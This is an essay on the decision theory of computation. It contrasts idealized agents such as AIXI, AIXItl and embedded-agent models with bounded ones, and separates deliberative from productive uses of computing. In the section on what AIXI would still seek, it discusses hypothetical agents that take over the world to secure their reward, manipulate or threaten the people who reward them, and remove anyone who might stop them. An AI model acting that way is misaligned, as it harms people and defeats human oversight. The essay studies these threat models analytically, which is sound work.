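A logically omniscient agent would still pay up to 8.8 units to see the barometer. Similarly, an idealized weather forecaster would pay for more readings from satellites and ground stations, but not for a supercomputer to turn the readings into a forecast. It might buy another forecaster's prediction, but only if that prediction used readings or other facts that the idealized forecaster didn't have.

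Some tasks look like thinking but also require action. Halpern and Pass imagine a safe containing a secret number between 1 and 1,000, which is worth $1,000,000 to the person who learns it. The safe's combination is 40 binary digits long. Halpern and Pass argue that the first 20 digits seem to have no value of information in the usual sense, because learning them doesn't change the probability of any secret number. People would still pay for those digits, because they cut the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. The usual calculation leaves out the work of trying them. An idealized agent can't deduce the combination either, so it would pay for the digits if each attempt takes time.

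An idealized agent can also learn something from the output of a physical computer. It could have a machine calculate a digit of pi and compare the result with the digit it already knows. It would learn nothing about pi, but it might find out that the machine was faulty. That could matter if the agent owned the machine, since a working computer can earn rent or do other useful jobs even for an owner who doesn't need help thinking.

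## AIXI and what it does and does not want

AIXI is an idealized agent that has to learn about its world from scratch. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) built it from two older theories. Decision theory gives the best action for an agent that already knows the probabilities. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction works for sequences from an unknown source, but its predictor only observes. AIXI uses Solomonoff's method to predict and then takes the best action according to its predictions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the AIXI framework as today's best understanding of machine superintelligence in the limit.

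### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI and its environment take turns in numbered cycles. In cycle *k*, AIXI takes an action *a*ₖ and the environment returns a perception *x*ₖ. Each perception consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward *r*ₖ. AIXI's final goal is to collect as much reward as it can by the last cycle, *m*.

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every program *q* that could be turning its actions into perceptions. A program that is ℓ(*q*) bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, the chance of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit. Simple environments therefore start out with more weight than complicated ones. For any sequence of actions and perceptions, let ξ (the Greek letter xi) be the total weight of the programs that would print those perceptions in response to those actions:

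ξ(*x*₁…*x*ₘ | *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = Σ<sub>*q*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, summed over every *q* that prints *x*₁…*x*ₘ when given *a*₁…*a*ₘ.

In cycle *k*, AIXI then takes the action

*a*ₖ = argmax<sub>*a*ₖ</sub> Σ<sub>*x*ₖ</sub> … max<sub>*a*ₘ</sub> Σ<sub>*x*ₘ</sub> (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × ξ(*x*₁…*x*ₘ | *a*₁…*a*ₘ).

"Argmax" selects the action with the highest value. The bracket contains all the reward still to come. Each Σ sums over the possible perceptions in one cycle, and each "max" selects the best action in a later cycle, given everything AIXI will have perceived by then. Computer scientists call this alternation *expectimax*. The first *k* − 1 actions and perceptions inside ξ have already happened, so a program is excluded as soon as it fails to match what AIXI has perceived.

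Suppose only two programs still matter, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096. Dividing each weight by their total gives credences of 0.8 and 0.2 and doesn't change which action is best. In the last cycle, AIXI can pull one of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is the true environment, and the right lever gives a reward of 3 if the longer one is. Otherwise the reward is 0. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left one.

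Suppose AIXI has one cycle before that in which it can look through a window and find out which environment it is in. After looking, it will pull the lever that gives a reward there, so it can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. AIXI would give up as much as 0.6 units of reward to look. The expectimax formula automatically accounts for the value of looking, because the later "max" comes after the perception.

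### Why no computer can run it

Evaluating ξ would require determining which programs ever print the next perception. Some programs print a few perceptions and then run forever without printing another, and no algorithm can identify all of these. Hutter described a way to approximate AIXI that produces a series of candidate actions and eventually settles on the right one, although nobody could ever be sure that it had settled.

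Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ordinary computer can't approximate AIXI, as originally defined, in this way. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and such ties are difficult to detect. Another is that, with an infinite future, the original definition of value counts only futures in which the interaction never ends. Leike and Hutter solved both problems by accepting any action within a small margin of the best and defining value differently. The resulting agent has an *anytime algorithm*, which we can stop whenever we like and take its latest answer. That answer will be close to correct if the program has run for long enough.

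A faster computer is useful to anyone running the anytime algorithm. But AIXI is defined as the exact solution, so its definition contains no approximation that a faster computer could improve. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, note that a machine built to this definition would compute forever and never act.

### Where the thinking happens

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and the environment as two computers that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape and reads its perceptions from the other. Each computer also has a working tape that the other can't access. The environment reads an action only after the agent has written it, so no time passes in the environment while AIXI computes, however much computation the action takes.

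AIXI's actions can't speed up, slow down or improve its computation, because they affect only the environment and the computation happens outside it. As Yudkowsky (2015) puts it, AIXI also assumes that its future selves will update and maximize in the same way. The formula takes the maximum over each later action, so AIXI can't represent an action that would improve its later choices or brain damage that would impair them.

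AIXI doesn't assign credences to mathematical statements, so it isn't logically omniscient in exactly the sense of the last section. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, notes that logic plays no fundamental role in the theory. But ξ contains the actual output of every program, however long the program takes to run, which has the same effect as logical omniscience. Hutter explains that AIXI can easily break encryption based on large prime factors, as in Thomason's example, because a short program can describe the decryption. The theory measures only how many cycles AIXI needs for learning, not how long it computes. Hutter regards separating learning from computation time as one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible.

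In the digit bet, AIXI would first have to learn from experience that the bookmaker pays according to the digits of pi. Once programs that follow this rule have nearly all the weight, AIXI gives the right answer immediately.

We can add a supercomputer to the environment and let AIXI pay 5 units to have it calculate the digit. Suppose the digit is even. AIXI has credence 0.9 in a program where the supercomputer works and will print "even", and 0.1 in one where it is faulty and will print "odd". The two programs specify different printouts, so AIXI can learn which is true by running the machine. But the bookmaker pays for "even" in both, so AIXI gets 100 by answering immediately and 95 by running the machine first.

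The machine becomes useful if the bookmaker settles bets by reading its printout instead of checking the digit. Saying "even" now wins only if the machine works, so an immediate answer is worth 90 units. Running the machine first and repeating whatever it prints is worth 95, so AIXI gains 5 units, but it learns only about the machine, not about pi.

A bigger supercomputer would make no difference to AIXI. Every environment AIXI considers can be computed or at least approximated step by step, but AIXI itself cannot. For this reason, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI in some sense more powerful than its environments.

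The separation also rules out most of the strange cases in which another agent rewards or punishes someone for thinking. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) explains that in AIXI's framework, the environment's behavior can depend on AIXI's past and present actions but not on its policy, the rule it uses to choose them. A bookmaker can react to AIXI pressing a key on the supercomputer but not to its private calculations.

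### What AIXI would still seek

Besides useful information, AIXI has reason to seek control over whatever determines its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, imagine that a person rewards AIXI by pressing keys on a computer. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key is pressed. Since this is true, it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some plan would let AIXI take over the world and secure the maximum reward for the rest of its life, AIXI would then find it and carry it out.

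Hutter was less worried about this in 2003. He expected intelligent agents to manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, but thought AIXI would probably not tamper with its reward directly in a setting where reward serves survival, for much the same reason that most people avoid hard drugs. I think the two predictions are compatible. AIXI maximizes reward over its whole life, so it should leave the reward signal alone if tampering would soon get it killed, but tamper with it if it can first remove anyone who might stop it. Cohen and colleagues worry about the second case.

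Money, factories, robots and computers can all help AIXI gain reward, because they allow its actions to have larger effects. AIXI takes only one action per cycle, but a data center could steer a thousand robots between actions. AIXI would want the data center for the same reason it wants the robots, not to help it choose actions.

AIXI can therefore seek great power without seeking to think better. Its interest in power also depends on its situation. Cohen and colleagues designed a variant that maximizes only the reward in the current episode and works in a sealed room with a human operator. The episode ends when the operator leaves, so the agent has received all of that episode's rewards before it can affect the outside world. They proved, under a formal assumption about how the agent models the world, that it eventually learns that it gains nothing by meddling outside.

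Hutter discusses a robot that gets no reward once its battery runs down. AIXI could learn to charge the battery to avoid losing reward, if it learned in time. But it would represent the danger only as a change in what it perceives. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may tend toward highly risky behavior if it doesn't recognize that something might alter its computer or memory.

### AIXItl: limited thinking with fixed limits

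Hutter also designed AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. Its designer chooses a time limit *t*, a length limit *l* and a maximum length for proofs. Hutter gives the algorithm in nine steps, which come down to these:

1. Before the first cycle, write out every possible proof of the chosen length. Keep each program that one of the proofs shows will never overrate itself, meaning that it never predicts more reward for itself than the AIXI formula would.
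2. Throw away the programs that are longer than *l* bits.
3. In every cycle, run each remaining program for at most *t* steps. Each one proposes an action and rates how much reward it expects to get.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest rating, then wait for the next perception.

AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. It needs about 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t* computation time per cycle. If *l* is 100 bits, this is more than 10<sup>30</sup> times as long as one of the programs takes, and the search for proofs usually takes far longer.

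Unlike AIXI, AIXItl is a bounded agent. Hutter notes that no practical amount of preparation would let it factor the number behind a well-encrypted message. AIXItl gets closer to AIXI as its limits rise, so its designer has a reason to buy a bigger computer. AIXItl can't act on that reason, because its limits are part of its definition and none of its actions can change them. According to Orseau and Ring, neither AIXI nor AIXItl can predict or control how its actions might affect the device that computes it.

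AIXItl could still have a use for other computers. Suppose it faces the digit bet in a world with a reliable calculator, and the digit would take far more than *t* steps to work out. A short program can press the calculator's keys and repeat the printout. There may be a short proof that this program wins whatever the digit is, even if any proof that the digit is even would exceed the length limit. AIXItl would then pay the 5 units and use the calculator, as a sensible person would. So a bounded agent can gain from computation done elsewhere even if its model of the world does not include a faster version of itself.

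### Why an optimal agent leaves itself alone

AIXI can't rewrite itself, so it may seem unfair to conclude that it assigns no value to doing so. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) considers an agent that can rewrite itself. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the policy it will follow from then on, which may be its present policy or any other.

Let *h* be the history so far, *u*(*h*) its utility, γ a discount on the future and ρ the agent's predictions. Suppose that policy π responds to *h* by taking action *a* and handing over to policy π′. Hibbard defines the value of π with two equations:

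*v*(π, *h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ × *v*(π′, *ha*)

*v*(π, *ha*) = Σ<sub>*o*</sub> ρ(*o* | *ha*) × *v*(π, *hao*)

The first adds the present utility to the discounted value of what comes next. The second averages over the observations *o* that might follow the action. The optimal agent, π\*, always picks the action and policy that together have the highest value.

Hibbard's Proposition 8.1, which dates from 2012, is that π\* never changes its policy. It has three conditions. The environment can affect the agent only through observations, and learn about it only through its actions. The agent has adequate resources to calculate the equations. And it switches only if the new policy is strictly better. The proof is by contradiction:

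1. Suppose that after some history *h* the agent does switch, taking action *a* and adopting another policy π′. Because it switches only for a strict improvement, *v*(π′, *ha*) is greater than *v*(π\*, *ha*).
2. Both values are averages over the same observations with the same probabilities. So there must be at least one observation *o* after which π′ has a higher value than π\*.
3. After that observation, both policies have the same present utility and the same discount. The difference can come only from what they pick next, so π′ must pick a better combination of action and policy than π\* does.
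4. But π\* always picks the best combination there is, so this is impossible.

The agent can adopt any policy, but it keeps its current one because no other would do better. This is a precise version of Omohundro's remark that fully rational systems have no need for self-improvement. By the same argument, the agent leaves its utility function unchanged.

The condition about adequate resources excludes every real machine. Hibbard expects an agent that accounts for its limited resources to behave quite differently and try to get more computing power, because better approximations would give it more utility. But these equations can't represent that benefit, because they evaluate the future using the agent's present predictions ρ and leave out any improvement in ρ's accuracy. An agent short of computing power also can't simulate what it would work out if it had more. Hibbard's solution is an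 agent that learns from its past how its success depends on its resources.

### Agents computed by their own world

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI "dualistic" because these agents are made of different stuff from their environment and must be larger than it. An *embedded agent* is smaller than its environment and made of similar parts. Orseau and Ring tried, in two stages, to define intelligence for embedded agents.

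In the first stage, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's program and memory, but a separate device of unlimited power still runs the program and returns the result immediately. This agent could in principle predict that engineers will give it more efficient code. In the second stage, the environment itself runs the agent and so determines how much computation it gets, which makes a time limit unnecessary.

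The formula for the second stage is surprisingly short. Let π₁, π₂ and so on be the successive states of the agent, including its program and memory. The value of a history up to but not including time *t* is

*V*(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ<sub>πₜ</sub> ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ *u*(π₁…πₜ) + *V*(π₁…πₜ)].

Here ρ is the probability that the world turns the agent's past states into the next one, *u* is the utility of the history, and γₜ is the weight given to time *t*. There are no separate actions or observations, because everything the agent does is part of what the world does. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value among programs within some length limit.

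Computing power can matter in this model. Orseau and Ring consider it an advantage that an agent's actions can improve the physical device that computes the agent. A program that begins by building itself a faster processor has a higher value than one that doesn't if it achieves more utility.

Somebody outside the world would have to calculate this value for the starting program. The program with the highest value needn't contain the utility function or any estimate of what a faster processor is worth. Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define the starting program, such as its programmers, make genuine choices. Their model therefore describes which program its builders should want, but doesn't explain how an agent could decide for itself to get more computing power.

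The model also leaves open what the world is like, which it represents by ρ. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", and without ρ nobody can say whether faster processors help. In their example, an agent lives in a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The agent's utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. If moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, the best agent may need sophisticated ways to avoid them. If nothing ever hits the heart, an inert block might do just as well as a sophisticated agent.

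Critics have found the model too general to use. Hibbard objects that it provides no way to calculate ρ. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept that the most extreme version seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

An agent that reasons about its own future from inside the world faces a further difficulty. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their future selves as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naive approach can lead such an agent to put off an important task forever. Orseau and Ring avoid this kind of problem only because they compare agents from outside.

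### Recent embedded versions of AIXI

Much of the recent work starts from the fact that AIXI can't believe in a world that contains an exact copy of AIXI, because such a world isn't among the environments it considers.

The most direct remedy is to treat actions and perceptions as a single sequence and explain both with one program. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. They tested it in a very simple environment that repeats each action back to the agent as its reward. For some maliciously chosen sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions fail to converge on the right answer. A standard adjustment to the probabilities fixes this for environments without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. It still works out its entire formula before it acts, so, like AIXI, it gains nothing from a faster processor.

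Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of *reflective AIXI*, which researchers at MIRI proposed in 2015. It uses an imaginary device, a reflective oracle, that answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. The agent is then the same kind of machine as the environments it considers, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. One such oracle has an anytime algorithm, so an ordinary computer could approximate the agent. But Wyeth and Hutter describe reflective AIXI as "still a computationally unbounded model of intelligence", and say its treatment of repeated self-improvement isn't clear.

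Another variant, Self-AIXI, is unsure of its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and relies on predictions of what it will do afterwards. This drops AIXI's assumption that every later choice will be perfect, and an agent that assumes this can see no point in improving its choices. However, Self-AIXI learns about itself by weighing possible policies, and Wyeth and Hutter's account does not link the quality of its policy to the hardware it runs on.

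*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to worlds with several agents. According to *From AGI to ASI*, it solves the problems of AIXI's place in the world and of other agents like it by allowing environments that contain other universal agents. This changes what an agent can believe about the world, but it doesn't by itself make thinking use up resources or make more thinking useful.

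*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) is closer to Orseau and Ring. It treats the environment as a computation that can run any algorithm and also simulates the agent, so the agent's computing happens inside the world. Otherwise, the agent's actions couldn't affect how well it thinks. But as AIXItl shows, limiting an agent's computation isn't enough to make it want more computation. The agent would also need actions that raise the limit and a way to estimate how much that would improve its choices.

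## Computing to decide better and computing to produce more

An agent makes *deliberative use* of computation when it computes in order to choose better. It makes *productive use* of computation when the computing brings about what it wants, even if its choices are already the best possible. AIXI would want a data center for productive uses such as steering robots, but not for thinking.

Suppose an agent uses *d* units of computation to choose a plan and has *p* units available to carry it out. Let *V*(*d*, *p*) be the expected utility of the plan it chooses, not counting any utility lost by computing. A bounded agent's credences may be incoherent, so *V* uses the credences that a logically omniscient agent would have on the same evidence. Let *B*(*p*) be the expected utility of the best plan that can be carried out with *p* units.

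*V*(*d*, *p*) is at most *B*(*p*), because no amount of thinking can find a plan better than the best one. The difference between them is the most that further thinking could add. An idealized agent always picks the best plan, so its *V*(*d*, *p*) equals *B*(*p*) whatever *d* is. But *B*(*p*) can rise with *p* if extra machines make a better plan possible, and it never falls, because the agent can leave the extra machines switched off.

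The digit bet can illustrate both uses at once. Suppose the agent has a computer for ten hours, and each hour spent rendering a film it wants made is worth 1 unit. Calculating the digit takes five hours, so the 5 units that the agent gives up to calculate it are now lost rendering. An agent that answers by tossing a coin and renders for all ten hours can expect 50 + 10 = 60 units. If it calculates the digit first, it gets 100 + 5 = 105. An idealized agent answers correctly without calculating and gets 100 + 10 = 110.

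Suppose the agent has only four hours and can buy a fifth. The bounded agent can't finish the calculation in four hours, so it can expect 54 units. With a fifth hour it can get 100, so that hour is worth 46 units to it. The idealized agent goes from 104 units to 105, so the hour is worth 1 unit to it. If the hour costs half a unit, both will buy it, and someone who saw only the purchases couldn't tell the two agents apart.

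### A test for telling them apart

We can separate the two uses by imagining that a free adviser instantly tells the agent the best action at every moment for whatever hardware it has. Any gain from extra computing that remains is productive, and the rest is deliberative. With the adviser's help, the fifth hour is worth 1 unit to the bounded agent, so the other 45 units came from deliberation.

The adviser has drawn every conclusion from the agent's evidence but has no other evidence. If the adviser had more evidence, a barometer would count as an aid to thinking under the test, even though it supplies new evidence. Computing that runs a satellite or a microscope can count as productive because it helps the agent get evidence that reasoning alone could not supply.

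### Small changes to the goal

A robot that wants to win a single game of chess uses computing power to pick its moves. With the adviser's help, it would need none, though it might still want records of its opponent's past games, since the opponent's habits can't be worked out from the rules of chess. But Omohundro's robot wants to win as many games as possible, so even if every move were already perfect, it would still gain from machines that let it play a thousand opponents at once. If chess programs count as good players, it would also want more machines to run its opponents.

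A robot whose only goal is to *play* many games could make random legal moves, so it has little use for deliberation, but a great deal of hardware would let it play more games.

The same thing happens with pi. An omniscient agent that wants the digits *printed* already knows them all but lacks paper and ink. A bounded agent with this goal calculates the digits to find out which one to print next, so the calculation is a deliberative use, even though it looks like part of the production process. An agent that wants the digits *calculated*, like the one Bostrom describes, needs the calculation to happen in some machine, so it would want computers even if it knew every result in advance.

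Yet even an omniscient agent may want a computer for printing. If it can press only one key per second, it can type about 31.5 million digits in a year. A computer running a short program could supply a fast printer with many more. The agent would want the computer because its own output is slow, so this use is productive.

### Minsky's example

In a well-known thought experiment, somebody asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers and kills everyone in the process. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says the idea may have originated, in slightly different words, with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

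*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) distinguished two ways this could happen. The AI might be trying to help the person who asked, but fail to think far enough ahead to notice what its plan would do to them. Or its designers might have made solving the problem its only final goal. Yudkowsky thought the second would require extraordinary stupidity from the designers, because people want a proof only if someone will be alive to read it.

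A logically omniscient AI would have no reason for the conversion in either version. The helper would foresee the deaths, as long as they followed from its evidence. The AI whose only goal was the proof would already know it, because a proof is a logical consequence of the axioms, and would need only a way to write it down.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a rewritten version, posted five days after the original, of only about 76,000 lines, or about 1,500 pages at fifty lines to a page. A machine that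 knew this proof from the start would only need to print those pages.

Finding the proof was much harder. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge spent months on repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. The machine in the thought experiment wants its computers to search for a proof, which is a deliberative use.

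Checking the proof can be a way to decide better or a way to produce more, depending on who needs convincing. One of Rubinstein's checks of the short version took five hours. An omniscient machine would learn nothing about mathematics from running it. But if the machine's goal were for mathematicians to accept the proof, it would have reason to run the check for their benefit, which would be a productive use of computation.

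The example also depends on the machine having the goal of finding just one proof. An omniscient machine designed to write down as many proofs as possible would never run out of them, and it could use any amount of storage and printing equipment.

### Bostrom's cases

Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence could use more computing to create simulated lives and civilizations. If it wants those lives to exist, the use is productive. Knowing exactly how a simulated life would go doesn't make that life exist, at least in the usual model, where an idealized agent's reasoning takes place outside the world. But if an agent runs the same simulation to predict how people would react to a new law, the use is deliberative, and an omniscient agent could skip it.

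He also mentions running the superintelligence faster and for longer. Running for longer is mostly productive, since even an agent that makes perfect choices can achieve more with more time to act. Running faster is harder to classify. A bounded agent that becomes ten times as fast could think ten times as much about each action, which is deliberative. Or it could think as much as before about each action and act ten times as often, which is productive if the extra actions are useful. An idealized agent needs no time to think, but it may still have to wait for its next chance to act. If it sorts one parcel per action, it would value being able to act ten times per second instead of once.

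Bostrom gives a clear case of deliberation in his example of an agent that cares only about its home planet and gathers matter from elsewhere to calculate better ways of using the resources at home. He argues that such an agent might keep expanding indefinitely, even if each addition helped much less than the one before, because acquiring resources would keep getting easier too. The argument requires every addition to bring some benefit, however small. An omniscient agent would gain nothing from further calculation, so it would have no reason to collect computers for this purpose, even if doing so took very little effort.

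An agent that knew all of mathematics might still expand. Bostrom's other reason for gathering distant resources is to build stronger defenses around the home planet, and the agent would still need physical defenses against threats such as asteroids.

His most surprising case is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check again and again that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications.

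This is partly a search for information. Suppose success is worth 100 units and the agent has a credence of 0.99 that all the paperclips are sound. Each test catches a defective batch nine times in ten, independently of the other tests, and never raises a false alarm. The agent can always repair any defect it finds. The first test then adds 0.01 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.9 units of expected utility, the second adds 0.09, and the third adds 0.009. The gains never reach zero, so the agent would keep testing as long as the tests used no resources that it could put to better use.

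All of this applies even to a logically omniscient agent, because logic alone can't establish that a particular paperclip is sound. A bounded agent could also have reason to check because it might have miscounted or misread its own measurements. A logically omniscient agent would learn nothing from analyzing the same photograph again, so it would want a second photograph, preferably from a different camera.

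Yudkowsky argued that once an agent has fulfilled a "once-off" goal, which no later event can undo, its continued existence has no value for that goal. Bostrom's agent keeps going, though, because it can't be certain it has fulfilled its goal. The same doubt could lead the machine with the Riemann proof to keep inspecting its printout for smudges. Omniscience would remove the machine's reason to search for a proof, but wouldn't guarantee that it used few resources.

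### Computers that act on the agent's behalf

The distinction is hardest to apply when an agent builds machines that make decisions for it. Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so instructions from Earth would arrive too late to help a vehicle there when it starts to slip. Bostrom's self-replicating probes travel beyond the Solar System, where getting a reply from Earth would take years.

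Even an idealized agent that knows the best response to anything a probe might encounter would find it much more practical to give the probe a processor than a complete list of instructions. If the probe can receive any of ten readings at each of twenty steps, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences of readings, far too many to store a separate instruction for each on board. A processor can instead work out a good response when the readings arrive.

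So an agent that gains nothing from thinking more itself can still have good reason to build machines that think, and to make them think better. The computing is deliberative for the probe, since it improves the probe's choices. But it is productive for the agent that launched the probe, because it helped even though that agent's own choices were already perfect. To apply the test, we therefore have to specify whose choices we are holding fixed.

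The same applies to copies and subordinates. Omohundro expects systems to copy themselves, or to create other agents that promote their utility, and to spread these out so that no single accident can destroy them all. Copies can also do more work at once. Neither benefit depends on the original reasoning poorly, so an omniscient agent would want copies too. But it wouldn't need them for analysis, whereas a bounded agent might make a hundred copies and have each one examine a different line of play in a chess game.

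Yudkowsky argued that, strictly speaking, a typical agent wants the future to contain an effective agent with its goals, rather than wanting to make itself more effective. A newcomer from another star with the same goals would do just as well. On this view, even an idealized agent could want cognitive enhancement for someone else.

Taking computers to keep them away from rivals fits neither definition, because it works even if the computers stay switched off. Omohundro points out that an agent that gets to resources first can prevent others from using them. An omniscient agent that wants no computation might still want computers if a rival could use them to plan an attack or to buy up scarce materials.

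### How the motives change as reasoning improves

An AI might acquire computers to find answers it doesn't have, to put them to some other use, or only to keep them from someone else. Predicting that it will acquire them doesn't establish which of these reasons it has.

Common statements of instrumental convergence tend not to distinguish these motives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes one by Adam Bales and colleagues that lists "resource-acquiring" and "self-improving" subgoals together. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes resources, information and cognitive enhancement as "all clearly ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals". This is true of most agents, but an idealized agent gains power only from resources and information.

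Yudkowsky came closer to separating these two uses of computing in 2001. He wrote that converting the solar system into computers or "motor effectors", meaning machinery that moves things, is a convergent goal for agents whose final goals benefit from massive computing power or physical capabilities. However, he distinguished computing from physical action, and an agent can use computing for either deliberation or production. For example, an agent needs computing power both to search for a proof and to run simulated lives, but an omniscient agent would need it only for the simulated lives.

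The difference matters most for very capable systems. Suppose a chess robot can play 100 games a day on each machine it owns, and that even perfect play would win only 95 percent of them because some opponents would draw. At first the robot wins 30 percent, so better thinking could add at most 65 wins a day per machine, and a second machine would add 30. Once it wins 90 percent, its deliberative motive has almost disappeared, because better thinking can add at most 5 wins a day per machine. Its productive motive has tripled, because a second machine would now add 90.

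Productive motives don't always grow like this. If a better design lets one machine finish a fixed job that used to take ten, the agent will want fewer machines. But productive motives don't generally tend to vanish as reasoning improves.

Deliberative motives vanish in the limit, but they don't necessarily shrink steadily on the way. In the digit bet, the first four hours of calculation are worthless without the fifth, which is worth 46 units to a bounded agent that has already done the other four. New resources can also create new decisions. A robot with one machine has to choose moves for 100 games a day, while an agent with factories on several planets has to coordinate all of them, and it may fall further short of the best plan than it did when it owned less. Better reasoning reduces the value of further thought only if the agent's problems don't get harder at the same time.

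An agent's behavior after it solves its problem can reveal more about why it bought computing than the purchase itself does. An agent that wants only to win the digit bet has no reason to pay for more computing once it has the digit, while an agent that wants pi calculated still does, because there is always another digit to compute.

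## Beliefs that thinking alone can change

A person who works out a digit of pi gets a new credence without any new evidence about the world. I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free observations, called credences that can change this way *evolving* probabilities, and later *dynamic* ones. In one of his examples, a chess player who studies a position can become more confident of winning although no piece has moved.

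The standard model does not allow thinking alone to change beliefs. Leonard Savage described this difficulty in 1967 but did not solve it. That year, Ian Hacking proposed a way to keep the laws of probability while dropping logical omniscience, and several later philosophers have built on his proposal.

### Worlds the agent has not ruled out

Hacking's proposal starts from the *Dutch book argument*, a familiar argument for the laws of probability. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that a digit is even and 0.6 that it is odd. The agent values a bet that pays 100 units if the digit is even at 60, and it values a bet that pays 100 if the digit is odd at 60 too. Even a bookmaker who doesn't know the digit can sell the agent both bets for 59 each. The agent pays 118 and gets back 100, so it loses 18 units whatever the digit is.

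"Whatever the digit is" here covers both even and odd, although one of them is logically impossible. The standard argument covers only logically possible worlds, where anyone who pays any amount for a bet on the wrong parity is sure to lose, so it requires certainty about the digit.

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) develops Hacking's alternative, which is to include the worlds that are *personally possible* for the agent. These are the worlds the agent hasn't yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. Someone who doesn't know that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man may not have ruled out a world in which Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker and Ture wasn't. Similarly, someone who has never seen Euclid's proof may not have ruled out a world with only finitely many primes. Pettigrew includes such worlds because he thinks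 being rational means doing the best you can from your own limited perspective.

Bruno de Finetti proved that credences avoid a sure loss across a set of worlds exactly when they are a weighted average of the truth values in those worlds, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Pettigrew's rule, *Personal Probabilism*, requires an agent's credences to be such an average across its personally possible worlds, the ones it hasn't ruled out. An argument about accuracy leads to the same rule, because if an agent breaks it, some other credences would be closer to the truth in every one of those worlds.

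The rule gets stricter as the agent works things out. Suppose sentence *C* means "*A* or *B*", but the agent hasn't noticed. There are eight ways for the three sentences to be true or false, and the rule allows any credences in them, even 0.9 in *A* and 0.1 in *C*. Once the agent recognizes what *C* means, only four of the eight remain. Its credence in *C* must then be at least as high as its credence in either *A* or *B*, and no higher than the sum of the two. If it then works out that *A* and *B* can't both be true, its credence in *C* must equal that sum.

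### The digit bet for an agent that doesn't know the digit

Before calculating, the agent in the digit bet hasn't ruled out "even" or "odd". It knows that exactly one is right, so its credences must add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.5 each. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, also gives 0.5 as the intuitive credence that the googolth digit of pi is odd.

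Answering immediately then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50 units, whichever answer the agent gives. Calculating first leads to a right answer in both of the worlds it considers possible, so

value of calculating = (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100) − 50 = 50.

After subtracting the 5 units that the calculation costs, thinking is worth 45 units. For the idealized agent, the same calculation was worth −5.

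Only one of the four assumptions behind the zero-value result has changed. The agent's credences are no longer coherent in the standard sense, so it is no longer logically omniscient. This change alone is enough to give thinking a positive value. Good's theorem still holds, because the agent obeys the laws of probability across its own, larger set of worlds.

The figure of 45 depends on the credence of 0.5. If *p* is the agent's credence in the answer it thinks likelier, it can expect 100*p* units from answering now and 95 from calculating first, so calculating is worth 95 − 100*p*. This is 15 units at a credence of 0.8 and zero at 0.95.

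Personal Probabilism doesn't settle what *p* should be. An agent that has done no calculation may be 99 percent confident that the digit is even, and it will then refuse to spend 5 units to find out. This seems foolish, but the agent breaks no rule, since credences of 0.99 and 0.01 are as coherent as 0.5 and 0.5. The proposal therefore explains how thinking can have value, but estimating that value reliably also requires sensible starting credences.

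### Discovering that one thing follows from another

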